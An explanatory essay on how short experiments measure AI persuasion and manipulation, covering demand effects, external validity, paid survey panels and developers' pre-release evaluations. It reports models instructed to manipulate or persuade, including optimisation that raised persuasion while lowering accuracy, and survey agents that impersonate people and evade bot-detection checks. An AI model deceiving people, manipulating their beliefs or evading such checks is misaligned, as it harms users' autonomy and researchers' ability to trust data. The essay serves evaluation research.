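# What short studies of AI manipulation can and cannot tell us about deployed and future AI

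## What does a short manipulation study measure?

AI manipulation studies are experiments that test whether a conversation with an AI system changes what people believe or do. In most of them, researchers recruit adults through a website that pays people to take surveys, have each participant chat once with a chatbot for some minutes, and compare opinions from before and after the chat. A short study is one with a single session of AI contact and outcomes that researchers measure in that session or soon after. AI developers cite such studies when they decide whether a model is fit for release, so it matters what the studies measure. Outside the studies, people use AI by choice, often for months, and some systems keep information from earlier conversations.

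Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by deceiving them or exploiting a bias. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence and succeeds only if that evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the contrast with two AI models, one that gives someone the facts they need to make a sensible decision about their health and another that frightens them into a bad one.

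Both models could produce the same change in an opinion rating. Somebody who moves from 40 to 50 on a scale adds ten points to the result, whether sound evidence or a scare changed their mind. Much of the evidence cited on AI manipulation is therefore, strictly speaking, evidence on AI persuasion. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind, call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics separately in the transcripts.

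### A typical protocol

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment of this kind.

1. The participant, an English-speaking adult in the UK, signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and passes a short writing test.
2. They read a consent form, which mentions that they may talk with an AI model, and answer questions about themselves.
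3. Software picks a political issue for them at random. They rate their agreement with three statements of one opinion on that issue, from 0 to 100, and explain their view in their own words.
4. Software assigns them at random either to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, whose members have no such conversation. (A few participants read a fixed message instead.)
5. Those in the conversation group chat with a language model that has instructions to win them over to a set position. They must stay for two turns to earn their fee and may continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.
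6. Everyone rates the same statements again, gives reasons for any change, and reads a debriefing.

People may answer differently the second time for reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot: they have thought about the issue a little longer, or they misread the scale at first. The control group has the same reasons to change, so comparing the two groups removes them. The result is the average treatment effect:

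average treatment effect = mean second rating with the conversation − mean second rating without it

Participants are randomly assigned to have the conversation or not, so with enough of them the two groups start out nearly alike, and a clear difference at the end must come from the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for participants' first ratings, which makes the estimate more precise. They report effects in points on the 100-point scale. To compare results across scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. With an SD of 25 points, a 10-point effect is 0.4 SD.

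Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team collected 76,977 responses in three rounds from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. The experiment covered 19 models and 707 political positions. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points toward the model's side, and 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with that side. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion 6.1 points, which was 2.9 points less than a conversation with the same model.

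The 9.4-point effect is an average, so it doesn't show how much any one person moved. A shift of that size would take someone who started at 45 across the midpoint, from mild opposition to mild support, but would leave someone who started at 20 still opposed. It may be that nobody moved by 9.4 points, since the average would be the same if one participant in five had moved by 47 and the rest had stayed put. The study can't measure the effect on an individual, because each person either had the conversation or did not, and nobody knows what they would have answered in the other case. One indirect clue is that giving the model information about the participant, such as their first rating and their reasons for it, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories that different people respond to the same arguments in broadly similar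 ways. It is weaker evidence about rare, extreme reactions, which could disappear in such an average.

### What made the models persuasive

The team also randomised how the model argued. Telling it only to be as persuasive as possible yielded 8.3 points, while telling it to supply plenty of facts and evidence yielded 10.6, or 27% more. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making a case.

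Post-training, the training a model receives after learning from its initial mass of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most effective method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to a base of 7.3 for the open-source Llama models, enough to make a small one as persuasive as GPT-4o. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, the gain was only 0.6 points. Developers' ordinary training also seems to matter a great deal. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, while a hundredfold increase in the computing power behind a model would add an estimated 3.2. With the most favourable combination of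 model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the falsehoods themselves won people over. When they told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, predicted persuasion. The result doesn't fit neatly under either of the two definitions. Participants responded to what looked like evidence, as in rational persuasion, but a fair part of that evidence was wrong, and we can't use an opinion rating to divide the 9.4 points between the two definitions.

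### True of the participants, true elsewhere

Internal validity concerns whether these conversations changed the opinions of the people in the study. External validity is how far a result holds for other people, systems, outcomes, settings and times. The experiment's internal validity is strong. Participants were assigned at random, and between 1.7% and 3.5% of them dropped out afterwards. The main results held when assuming that these dropouts had not changed their opinions. It is still unclear whether a rating reflects a person's real opinion.

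A larger sample does not improve external validity. Tens of thousands of responses make an estimate precise for people like the participants in a survey like this one, but they don't show whether the estimate holds for private conversations at home. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) names three differences between a laboratory and ordinary life: who chooses to take part, the artificial environment, and the participants' awareness that someone is studying them. For conversations with AI, it is more useful to distinguish five: the people, the AI system, the outcome, the setting and the time.

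The participants in a short manipulation study may differ from the people who use a deployed chatbot. They are adults recruited through a survey website who take part in research for money and can pass a writing test. The chatbot's users may also include a man who lost his wife last month and writes to it every night. The study would overstate the effect on him if the participants follow the arguments more closely than he would, and understate it if they have less need of somebody to trust.

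The AI system in the experiment was instructed to persuade. An assistant that helps somebody with a tax form, without any such instruction, may have almost no influence on their politics. But a company could train an assistant on what keeps users coming back and unintentionally produce one that influences people more effectively than any of the 19 models.

The study measured positions on a scale, which participants can change without consequence. Voting or transferring money has more serious consequences, so a shift in ratings may never change what people do. Ratings can also understate a chatbot's influence. For example, a question about immigration policy would not detect that a user had slowly come to consult the chatbot before every decision.

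Participants sat through a political argument because that was the job. Outside the study, they could have closed the window, and Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to hold such conversations a critical bottleneck for AI persuasion in the real world. On the other hand, participants had just read a consent form for a research study, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home may be less on guard.

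The last difference is the time over which effects are measured. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its immediate effect remained, so an estimate made the same day overstates the lasting change. But a person who talks to the same system every day for a year has hundreds of such conversations, and the estimate from a nine-minute one may understate their combined effect.

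Each of the five can therefore bias an estimate up or down, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. They also may not be small. List describes an experiment in which Huber and colleagues used several research designs to test whether competition affects moral behaviour, with thousands of online participants. The results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of participants. A margin of error normally reflects only sampling error.

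### Who relies on short studies

Google ran a short manipulation study before it released Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people in the UK took part through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to push them toward a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether participants would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro influenced participants more than the flashcards did on most measures. It did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results did not come near the company's alert threshold.

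On that basis Google concluded that the model had not reached its critical capability level for harmful manipulation, and this finding, together with tests of other dangers, cleared the model for release. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, over the course of interactions, with severe harm as a reasonable expectation. This is rather different from a petition in a survey, so the conclusion depends on an argument that the survey results apply outside the study. King, writing for the same company, cautions that behaviour in a controlled laboratory setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse with a critical level, and still counts a model that stays below all the thresholds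 as an acceptable risk. Other developers also assess the danger, including xAI in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. As worded in August 2026, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models agree to assess. The definition covers strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". It gives special weight to conversations of several turns and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A typical short study matches the emphasis on conversations better than the emphasis on undetectable influence, because its participants know that they are in an experiment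 and that they may be talking to an AI.

The Code is unusually explicit about validity. Developers who sign it commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and the glossary suggests that they document how the test environment differs from the real world. The glossary's definition of external validity covers only whether a test is a good proxy for the model's behaviour outside it, but for manipulation, people's reactions have to carry over as well. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office discussed in July 2026 how information on real-world use could complement pre-release evaluations.

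### The case for artificial experiments

An experiment can teach us about the world without resembling it. List, an economist known mainly for experiments in real markets, argues that the laboratory has an advantage fieldwork cannot replace, because researchers can enforce the conditions that make a causal conclusion sound and build exactly the situation a theory describes. Records of ordinary chatbot use don't offer this control. People who discuss immigration with a chatbot differ in many ways from people who don't, and any of those differences could explain a later difference in their opinions. Random assignment prevents those differences from determining who has the conversation.

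The defence works best for comparisons. When a study tests whether a chatbot persuades better with facts than with stories, both groups of participants are in the same artificial setting, so much of that setting's effect cancels out. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their sample. Earlier research found that effects among online survey workers correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative surveys, so the ranking of techniques probably carries over even if the absolute sizes do not. The finding that facts persuade better than stories is therefore more likely to hold outside their experiment than the 9.4-point estimate. However, even the ranking is supported only by other surveys, not by evidence from ordinary chatbot use.

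List is clear that the defence does not justify every use of a laboratory result. A laboratory game might show that people give much more to others when giving becomes cheaper, but a city considering a tax break for charitable donations might still learn little from it. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* argues that the validity an experiment needs depends on its purpose. A test of a theory needs internal validity but not external validity, while advice to policymakers needs both. A study used to decide whether to release a model to the public also needs both.

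The same article describes what experimental economists have long called the mutual-internal-validity problem. An experiment produces some phenomenon, researchers build a theory to explain it, and the theory then shapes the next experiment. After a few rounds, the theory can fit the experiments very well but describe nothing outside the laboratory. AI persuasion research can have an automated version of this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on rating changes in their survey, then tested it in another survey of the same form. The model gives a high score to replies that change ratings in such a survey, whether or not they would persuade anyone elsewhere. The 2.3 points it added for the Llama models are a sound result for that survey, but repeating the survey with newer models would not show how much of the gain holds outside it.

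## Do participants change their minds or only their answers?

A participant in a persuasion experiment rates an opinion, listens to a chatbot argue one side for several minutes, and then answers the same question again. Participants can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find, so some may move their answer toward the chatbot's side without having changed their mind. This is called a demand effect.

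Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. The control group also answers twice, but nobody has argued with its members in between, so they have little reason to think that anyone wants a different answer. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, break the result of an experiment into three parts, which for a persuasion experiment are:

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the conversation group − demand effect in the control group

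If both groups felt the same pressure to give the answers the researchers seemed to want, its effect would cancel out when the groups were compared. It probably doesn't cancel here, because the conversation itself hints at what the study is testing. Zizzo (2009) argues that this pressure is usually a problem only when it pushes answers in the direction the hypothesis predicts. In a persuasion study it does, since a participant who goes along with the chatbot also confirms that AI persuades. Some unknown part of the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured could therefore be politeness.

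### Pressure to stay put

Asking the same question twice also creates an opposite pressure, because someone who answered 40 ten minutes ago may not want to look fickle by answering 60 now. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no sign that a first measurement distorts results. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this with 13,163 US adults and six political science experiments. In each experiment, some participants gave their opinion only after the treatment and others gave it both before and after. Asking beforehand shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%), and the number of other questions in between made little difference. These experiments did not include AI conversations, but if the same percentage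 held for them, a true shift of 11.75 points would be measured as 9.4.

It is less certain that the wish to look consistent causes the shrinkage. The shrinkage was concentrated among participants who could correctly say whether their answer had changed, which fits the idea that people remember their first answer and stay close to it. But participants reported this after the treatment, which may have affected who got it right, so Jordan and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive. They also found that half of the participants whose answers had changed said their opinion had stayed about the same. Some of those changes will be careless clicking, but these participants don't look like people who knowingly adjusted an answer to please a researcher.

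The first rating can also differ from a participant's usual level of belief. In experiments on conspiracy theories, participants often describe a theory they believe and list their evidence before they rate it. Writing the evidence down may expose gaps and lower the rating, which leaves less for the chatbot to change. It may also make someone more confident than usual, in which case part of the later drop would be a return to their usual confidence. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by asking for the rating before the explanation.

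### Creating demand in order to measure it

Researchers can't directly observe how much a participant wants to please them, so De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth deliberately add pressure in both directions and measure how far answers move. They tell some participants that they expect people who read these instructions to give high answers, and tell others that they expect low ones. If these hints are stronger than whatever pressure the experiment already exerts, the answer people would give without any pressure lies between the two results.

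Suppose a chatbot argues for a congestion charge, and researchers add such hints in both the conversation group and the control group. The average ratings (invented here) are:

| | Told that researchers expect low ratings | Told that researchers expect high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 58 | 62 |
| No conversation | 49 | 51 |

With these numbers, the effect could be as small as 58 − 51 = 7 points or as large as 62 − 49 = 13. Demand might have inflated or reduced the measured effect, but it can't have produced all of it. If participants had been much more eager to please, with averages of 50 and 68 after a conversation and 44 and 56 without one, the bounds would run from −6 to 24 points. That range includes zero, so the chatbot might have persuaded nobody.

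De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to eleven standard tasks from experimental economics, such as dividing money with a stranger, with about 19,000 participants. Choices after the high and low hints differed by an average of 0.13 SD. When the researchers told participants that a higher or lower choice would do them a favour, the gap grew to 0.6 SD. On an opinion scale with an SD of 25 points, those gaps would be about 3 and 15 points. So people can change their answers a good deal when asked to, but a statement of what the researcher expects has only a modest effect.

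The method assumes that participants on average go along with a hint instead of defying it, and that the hint outweighs the demand already present. The second assumption is harder to accept for a persuasion study, because participants are told in a single sentence that researchers expect low ratings but get nine minutes of argument for high ones. If they believe the conversation over the sentence, even the group with the low hint still feels some pressure to give higher ratings, and the true effect could be less than 7 points.

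We can also learn little about opinions from the eleven tasks, because people lose nothing by misreporting an opinion. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) is more relevant. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. On average, this did not increase the effects. They then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, responded to the money in some experiments. In one about using military force against another country, the effect grew by 14 percentage points. Participants from a commercial survey panel did not respond to either the information or the money.

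Many of these participants may not have been paying attention. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, relays this objection from a researcher named Sood, and Mummolo and Peterson's data give it some support. When participants weren't told the hypothesis, 33% picked the right one from a list. Telling them beforehand raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the Mechanical Turk experiments that did so without offering money. Participants who didn't notice the hypothesis couldn't have acted on it. A chatbot that disagrees with you for several minutes is much harder to miss than a sentence in a survey, so Mummolo and Peterson's result is less reassuring for AI persuasion than for the experiments they repeated.

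The wider literature is divided on how much experimenter demand affects results. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from a review that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally prevents problems. According to *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)*, however, demand effects appear across many areas of psychology and generally work through subtle cues that researchers don't notice. If so, telling participants the hypothesis may not reproduce the kind of demand that matters.

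### Eight versions of one conversation

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested several of these explanations in AI conversations. In the first experiment, 1,290 US adults each named a conspiracy theory they believed, then chatted with GPT-4 for three rounds. In the standard version, the researchers told the model to talk participants out of the theory, and belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. Each of the other versions changed one thing about this setup.

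| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 10.9 | – |
| Overt | Participants learned that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 | −1.79 (−6.11 to 2.48) |
| Adversarial | Instructions presented the chat as a debate | 11.9 | 0.65 (−3.62 to 4.86) |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 0.55 (−3.73 to 4.88) |
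| Concise | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 | 2.69 (−1.49 to 6.90) |
| Belief-First | Participants rated the belief before listing their evidence | 10.3 | −0.79 (−4.86 to 3.36) |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 | 2.25 (−1.60 to 6.12) |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.17 (−11.39 to −2.83) |

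The Belief-First version provides evidence against the worry about the first rating. Participants who rated their belief before listing their evidence started at 82.5, not significantly different from 80.5, and then moved about as far. The Abstracted Summary version addresses the related possibility that people conceded only the evidence they had cited and still believed the theory.

The Overt version, which announced the AI's goal, is harder to interpret. If participants lower their ratings to please the researcher, announcing the goal should have made that easier and the effect larger, but the effect wasn't larger. The announcement may also have put people on their guard, which could have cancelled out any increase. And participants in the standard version would have learned the AI's goal from its first reply anyway. The result is better evidence that the effect doesn't depend on hiding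 the AI's goal than that participants weren't trying to please the researcher.

The No Facts version is more informative about demand, although Costello and colleagues designed it to test the role of evidence. Participants read the same introduction as in the standard version, and the model had instructions to make clear that it thought the theory was false, so the expected answer was just as obvious. Yet belief fell by only 3.8 points. If participants felt equally strong pressure to please in both versions, demand can account for no more than about a third of the standard effect. But the pressure could have been stronger in the standard version, because people may find it ruder to ignore a good argument than a touching story.

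Without evidence, the model relied on analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking participants to think of the victims of the 11 September attacks. A manipulative model could invent evidence, so the poor result doesn't show that manipulation is weak.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, added a control group that chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Participants' belief in their conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points in the control group and by 14.6 points in the group that had the standard conversation. Regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an extreme answer to give a less extreme one the next time, therefore can't explain most of the drop. A single message tailored to the participant's belief had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect.

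The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. The interval for the Overt version ranges from a 56% reduction to a 23% increase. The results therefore support Costello and colleagues' claim that none of the changes except removing the facts eliminated the effect, but they can't rule out sizeable contributions from the other features that were changed. Costello and colleagues also mention that the effect lasted two months in an earlier study, which seems unlikely if participants were only being polite. These findings all concern conspiracy theories, where there is usually plenty of evidence on one side, and may not apply to opinions about subjects such as tax policy.

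### A warning that halves the effect

Rand, a co-author of *Just the Facts*, also co-wrote a study that seems to contradict the Overt version. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political issue with a model that usually argued against their initial position. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

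The two findings don't conflict statistically. A 48.1% reduction of the standard effect in *Just the Facts* would be 5.2 points, which is inside the interval for the Overt version. The best estimates in raw points are close, at 2.06 for the warning and 1.79 for the announcement, although the effects they reduced were different sizes. The conspiracy experiment was too small to show whether an announcement matters as much as the warning did.

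The Overt version and the warning also told participants different things. In the Overt version, one added sentence said that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue, but the next sentences still called it "neutral and non-judgmental" and asked them to be open and honest. They knew the AI's goal but had no particular reason to distrust its facts, and the warning gave participants that reason. Similarly, a juror who knows that a lawyer is arguing for a client may still accept the lawyer's documents, but will read them differently after hearing that the lawyer leaves some out.

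One comparison in the warning study fits this explanation. In its second experiment, adding to the general warning which side the AI had been told to argue made no detectable difference. However, no group learned only the AI's side, so Orchinik and Rand can't separate the effect of knowing its aim from the effect of doubting its honesty. The subject may matter too, and they caution that warnings could work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. Testing both wordings on both subjects would show which difference matters.

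A warning that AI may manipulate them can itself create a demand effect, because participants may infer that the researcher hopes they will resist, and keep their answers steady for that reason. The warning did not significantly lower participants' trust in generative AI, which counts against this explanation, since participants trying to show that they had heeded the warning might have reported lower trust too. If the warning does protect people, then participants who suspect that a chatbot has instructions to sway them are already partly protected, and a study of them would understate the chatbot's influence on users who suspect nothing.

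### When the purpose has to stay hidden

Studies of manipulation are more vulnerable to these problems than studies of open persuasion. If a researcher explains that a chatbot will try to exploit a bias, participants can watch for it, and the experiment no longer tests what happens to people who haven't been warned. Researchers therefore often use a cover story, a false or incomplete account of the study's purpose. Participants in the standard version of *Just the Facts*, for example, read that the aim was to see how humans and AI engage with complicated topics. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment on racial attitudes in which participants were told that the study was about "people and places in the news".

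If participants see through a cover story, some may play along with what they take to be the real purpose, while others, whom psychologists call negativistic subjects, may do the opposite. Suspicion also weakens the bounding method, because participants who are used to second-guessing researchers have no reason to believe what the researchers say they expect. Readers often can't tell how serious the problem is. Klein, Doyen and colleagues, in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, found that the method sections of published experiments usually give little or no information about cues that might reveal the purpose.

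Participants may also feel safer than users at home. Most research on people needs approval from an ethics board, and participants who know this may assume that nobody will let them come to real harm. If a chatbot urges a participant to put their savings into an obscure fund, they may agree because they are confident that no money will leave their account, whereas at home they might ask who profits from the advice. The study would then overstate how easily the chatbot manipulates people. This is a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by reminding a random half of participants about the ethics review before the conversation and comparing how many in each half take the advice.

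## Do paid participants respond like ordinary users?

Most participants in AI persuasion studies take surveys regularly and for money. Google and Hackenburg and colleagues both recruited through Prolific. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), by the company's chief executive, puts its pool at more than 200,000 people. *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) reports that applicants go through over 50 checks of their identity and behaviour, and that 55% pass. Researchers can then add their own tests, as Hackenburg's team did with a writing test.

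Members of the pool also have a lot of practice. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) counted 712,930 submissions by 408 Prolific workers in just over three years, or about 1,750 per person. They had selected workers who used ChatGPT every week and had completed more than ten studies, so the average member of the pool has probably done fewer. But in their separate survey of 2,500 workers, which was open to newcomers, relatively few respondents had under 100 approved submissions. In a follow-up to that survey, 63% of respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly.

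The same people may take part in several AI persuasion studies. In 2026 Prolific had 53,504 active workers in the UK. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues had used 42,357 people from the UK, equal to about four-fifths of that number. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that used 14,779. Anyone who took part in both had already read a debriefing about the first chatbot when they talked to the second.

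Some groups of chatbot users are missing or rare in these studies, which admit only adults. Hackenburg and colleagues also required fluent English, which excludes most of the world's population. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and US in most comparisons. People in crisis are allowed to take part, but someone whose marriage has just ended probably won't fill in questionnaires that evening, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment that recruited such people to manipulate them.

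Paid participants may well include heavy users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Some workers in the study by Sehgal and colleagues used Character.AI. But researchers can't find out whether these participants respond differently unless they ask about such use. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship, romance and mental health to future work.

### When an unrepresentative sample does no harm

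Whether these gaps in the panel matter depends on how the effect varies from person to person. If we divide people into groups by some trait, then:

effect among users = sum over all groups of (group's share of users × effect in that group)

If the effect is the same in every group, the panel's mix of groups doesn't bias the estimate. If the effect varies between groups, researchers can correct the estimate by reweighting, which means counting each participant in proportion to their group's share of users divided by its share of the panel.

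A person's initial opinion is one trait that matters. In the experiment by Hackenburg's team, participants who disagreed with the chatbot at the start changed their opinions more. To take an example with invented numbers, such people might make up 40% of a panel but 60% of a chatbot's users.

| | Share of panel | Share of users | Weight | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed at the start | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 15 |
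| Everyone else | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 5 |

The panel's average effect is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 9 points. Weighting by the users' shares instead gives 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, which is correct if a panel member who disagrees responds like a user who disagrees.

Suppose 30% of a companion app's users have talked with it every day for months, and a panel includes no such people. Reweighting can't correct for their absence, because their weight would be 0.3 ÷ 0, which is undefined. If the effect on everyone else is 9 points, the average for the app is 12.3 if daily users move by 20 points and 6.9 if they move by 2. The panel data fit both equally well. Since an average effect on a 100-point scale can't exceed 100 points in either direction, the data alone show only that the app's average is between −23.7 and 36.3.

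Reweighting by age, sex and education wouldn't help, because the panel could match the app's users on all three and still contain nobody who talks to a chatbot every night. Having a handful of them wouldn't help much either. If daily users were 1% of a study with 1,000 participants, there would be about ten, five who had the conversation and five who didn't. With an SD of 25 points, the margin of error for their effect would be more than 30 points either way, and their answers would count for 30% of the final estimate. Researchers who want to know about these users have to recruit them specifically.

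### How well do results match across samples?

Comparisons between samples have mostly been reassuring. *Countering Antivax Misinformation via Social Media* reports that Coppock repeated 15 experiments and found similar effects among Mechanical Turk workers and random samples of the population. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* cites other analyses in which samples of whoever was easiest to recruit gave adequate estimates of treatment effects. However, only the Mechanical Turk workers responded to Mummolo and Peterson's offer of money.

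This evidence from survey experiments may not extend to long personal conversations. A typical experiment shows everyone in the treatment group the same short text, often about politics, so people can differ only in how they react to it. In a conversation, they also influence what the chatbot writes. Someone who says they feel alone will get different replies from someone who asks for statistics. Participants may rarely confide in a chatbot that they know belongs to a research team.

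Probability samples also consist of adults who agreed to answer a survey. If neither the paid sample nor the probability sample includes people who depend on a chatbot for company, their results can agree closely and still be wrong about those people.

*Beyond reweighting* uses 680 studies from 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses, to examine how well a result from one site predicts the result at another. An AI developer could run a similar, stricter test of paid participants by running the same persuasion experiment on panel members and on volunteers from among its users. It could then reweight the panel result and measure how far it still is from the users' result.

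### Participants that may not be people

Some participants may be AI programs. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses a language model to fill in surveys by itself, posing as an invented person. It made only 10 errors in 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch inattentive participants. It also made plausible typing mistakes and usually declined tasks that would have given it away, such as reciting the US Constitution.

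The agent also identified the purpose of an experiment about military strikes in 85% of trials of one version and 96% of the other, far more often than human participants identified the purpose of Mummolo and Peterson's experiments. An agent that guesses the hypothesis may then give answers that fit it, which would create a demand effect even though no person was answering. If an agent took part in a persuasion study, the researchers would also be measuring how well one language model persuades another.

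Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that it is much easier for an AI agent to complete a survey from a link than to keep up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is fair, and measurements from 2026 suggest that agents are still rare on the better panels.

The most informative evidence on AI agents answering paid surveys comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), because the researchers also tested 211 people in person to see how often humans fail tests meant to detect AI. They kept the five tests that worked best, including one for unnatural typing and two with instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed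 at least one test, compared with 6.0% of 200 respondents on Prolific, which was not significantly higher, and 41% on Mechanical Turk. One agent, whose designer knew the tests, escaped detection every time, but it took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. That loss will probably shrink as AI gets cheaper.

In a larger comparison, Gordon and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific paid for the work and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. Still, both teams found the same large gap between Mechanical Turk and the other sources.

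To see how much agents could distort a persuasion study, suppose they make up the same share of both groups. Then:

measured effect = share of people × effect on people + share of agents × effect on agents

If 6% of participants were agents and the measured effect was 9.4 points, the effect on people would be 10.0 points if the agents never moved, and 8.1 if they moved by 30 points each. With 41% agents, the same assumptions give 15.9 and −4.9 points. At the rate found on Prolific, agents would therefore be a minor problem, but a study on Mechanical Turk without good checks could be worthless.

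People who use a chatbot for some of their answers are harder to spot, and estimates of how common this is vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in total and found chatbot help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though people also copy text for reasons other than using a chatbot.

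Sehgal and colleagues had better evidence, because their 408 workers had shared their ChatGPT histories. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases. The histories leave out other chatbots, so the true figure for these workers could be higher. The rate in persuasion experiments could also be higher, since workers used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid studies. In over half of the affected submissions, ChatGPT had supplied something personal or subjective, such as an attitude, so it may occasionally supply the opinion rating itself. Such help could bias a result in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which it would shrink an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 SD if 10% of responses were affected, and another in which it would inflate an effect by 2.3 percentage points if 4.4% were.

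Panels have responded with more screening. Prolific asks members for occasional video selfies, and since February 2026 it has offered a check for non-human behaviour on every question. Bradley promises researchers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent. Video checks seem to work at present. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with only 17% of agents. People who get help from a chatbot face little risk of being refused payment. Sehgal and colleagues examined 60 submissions in which a worker had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions and the payment decision was on record, and researchers had approved payment for all of them.

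In *Mission Possible*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly at first, then continuing with participants who give high-quality answers. This should remove both AI agents and careless people. But deployed chatbots have careless users too, so screening them out can make the sample less representative of ordinary users even as it improves the data.

### Does the panel raise or lower the estimate?

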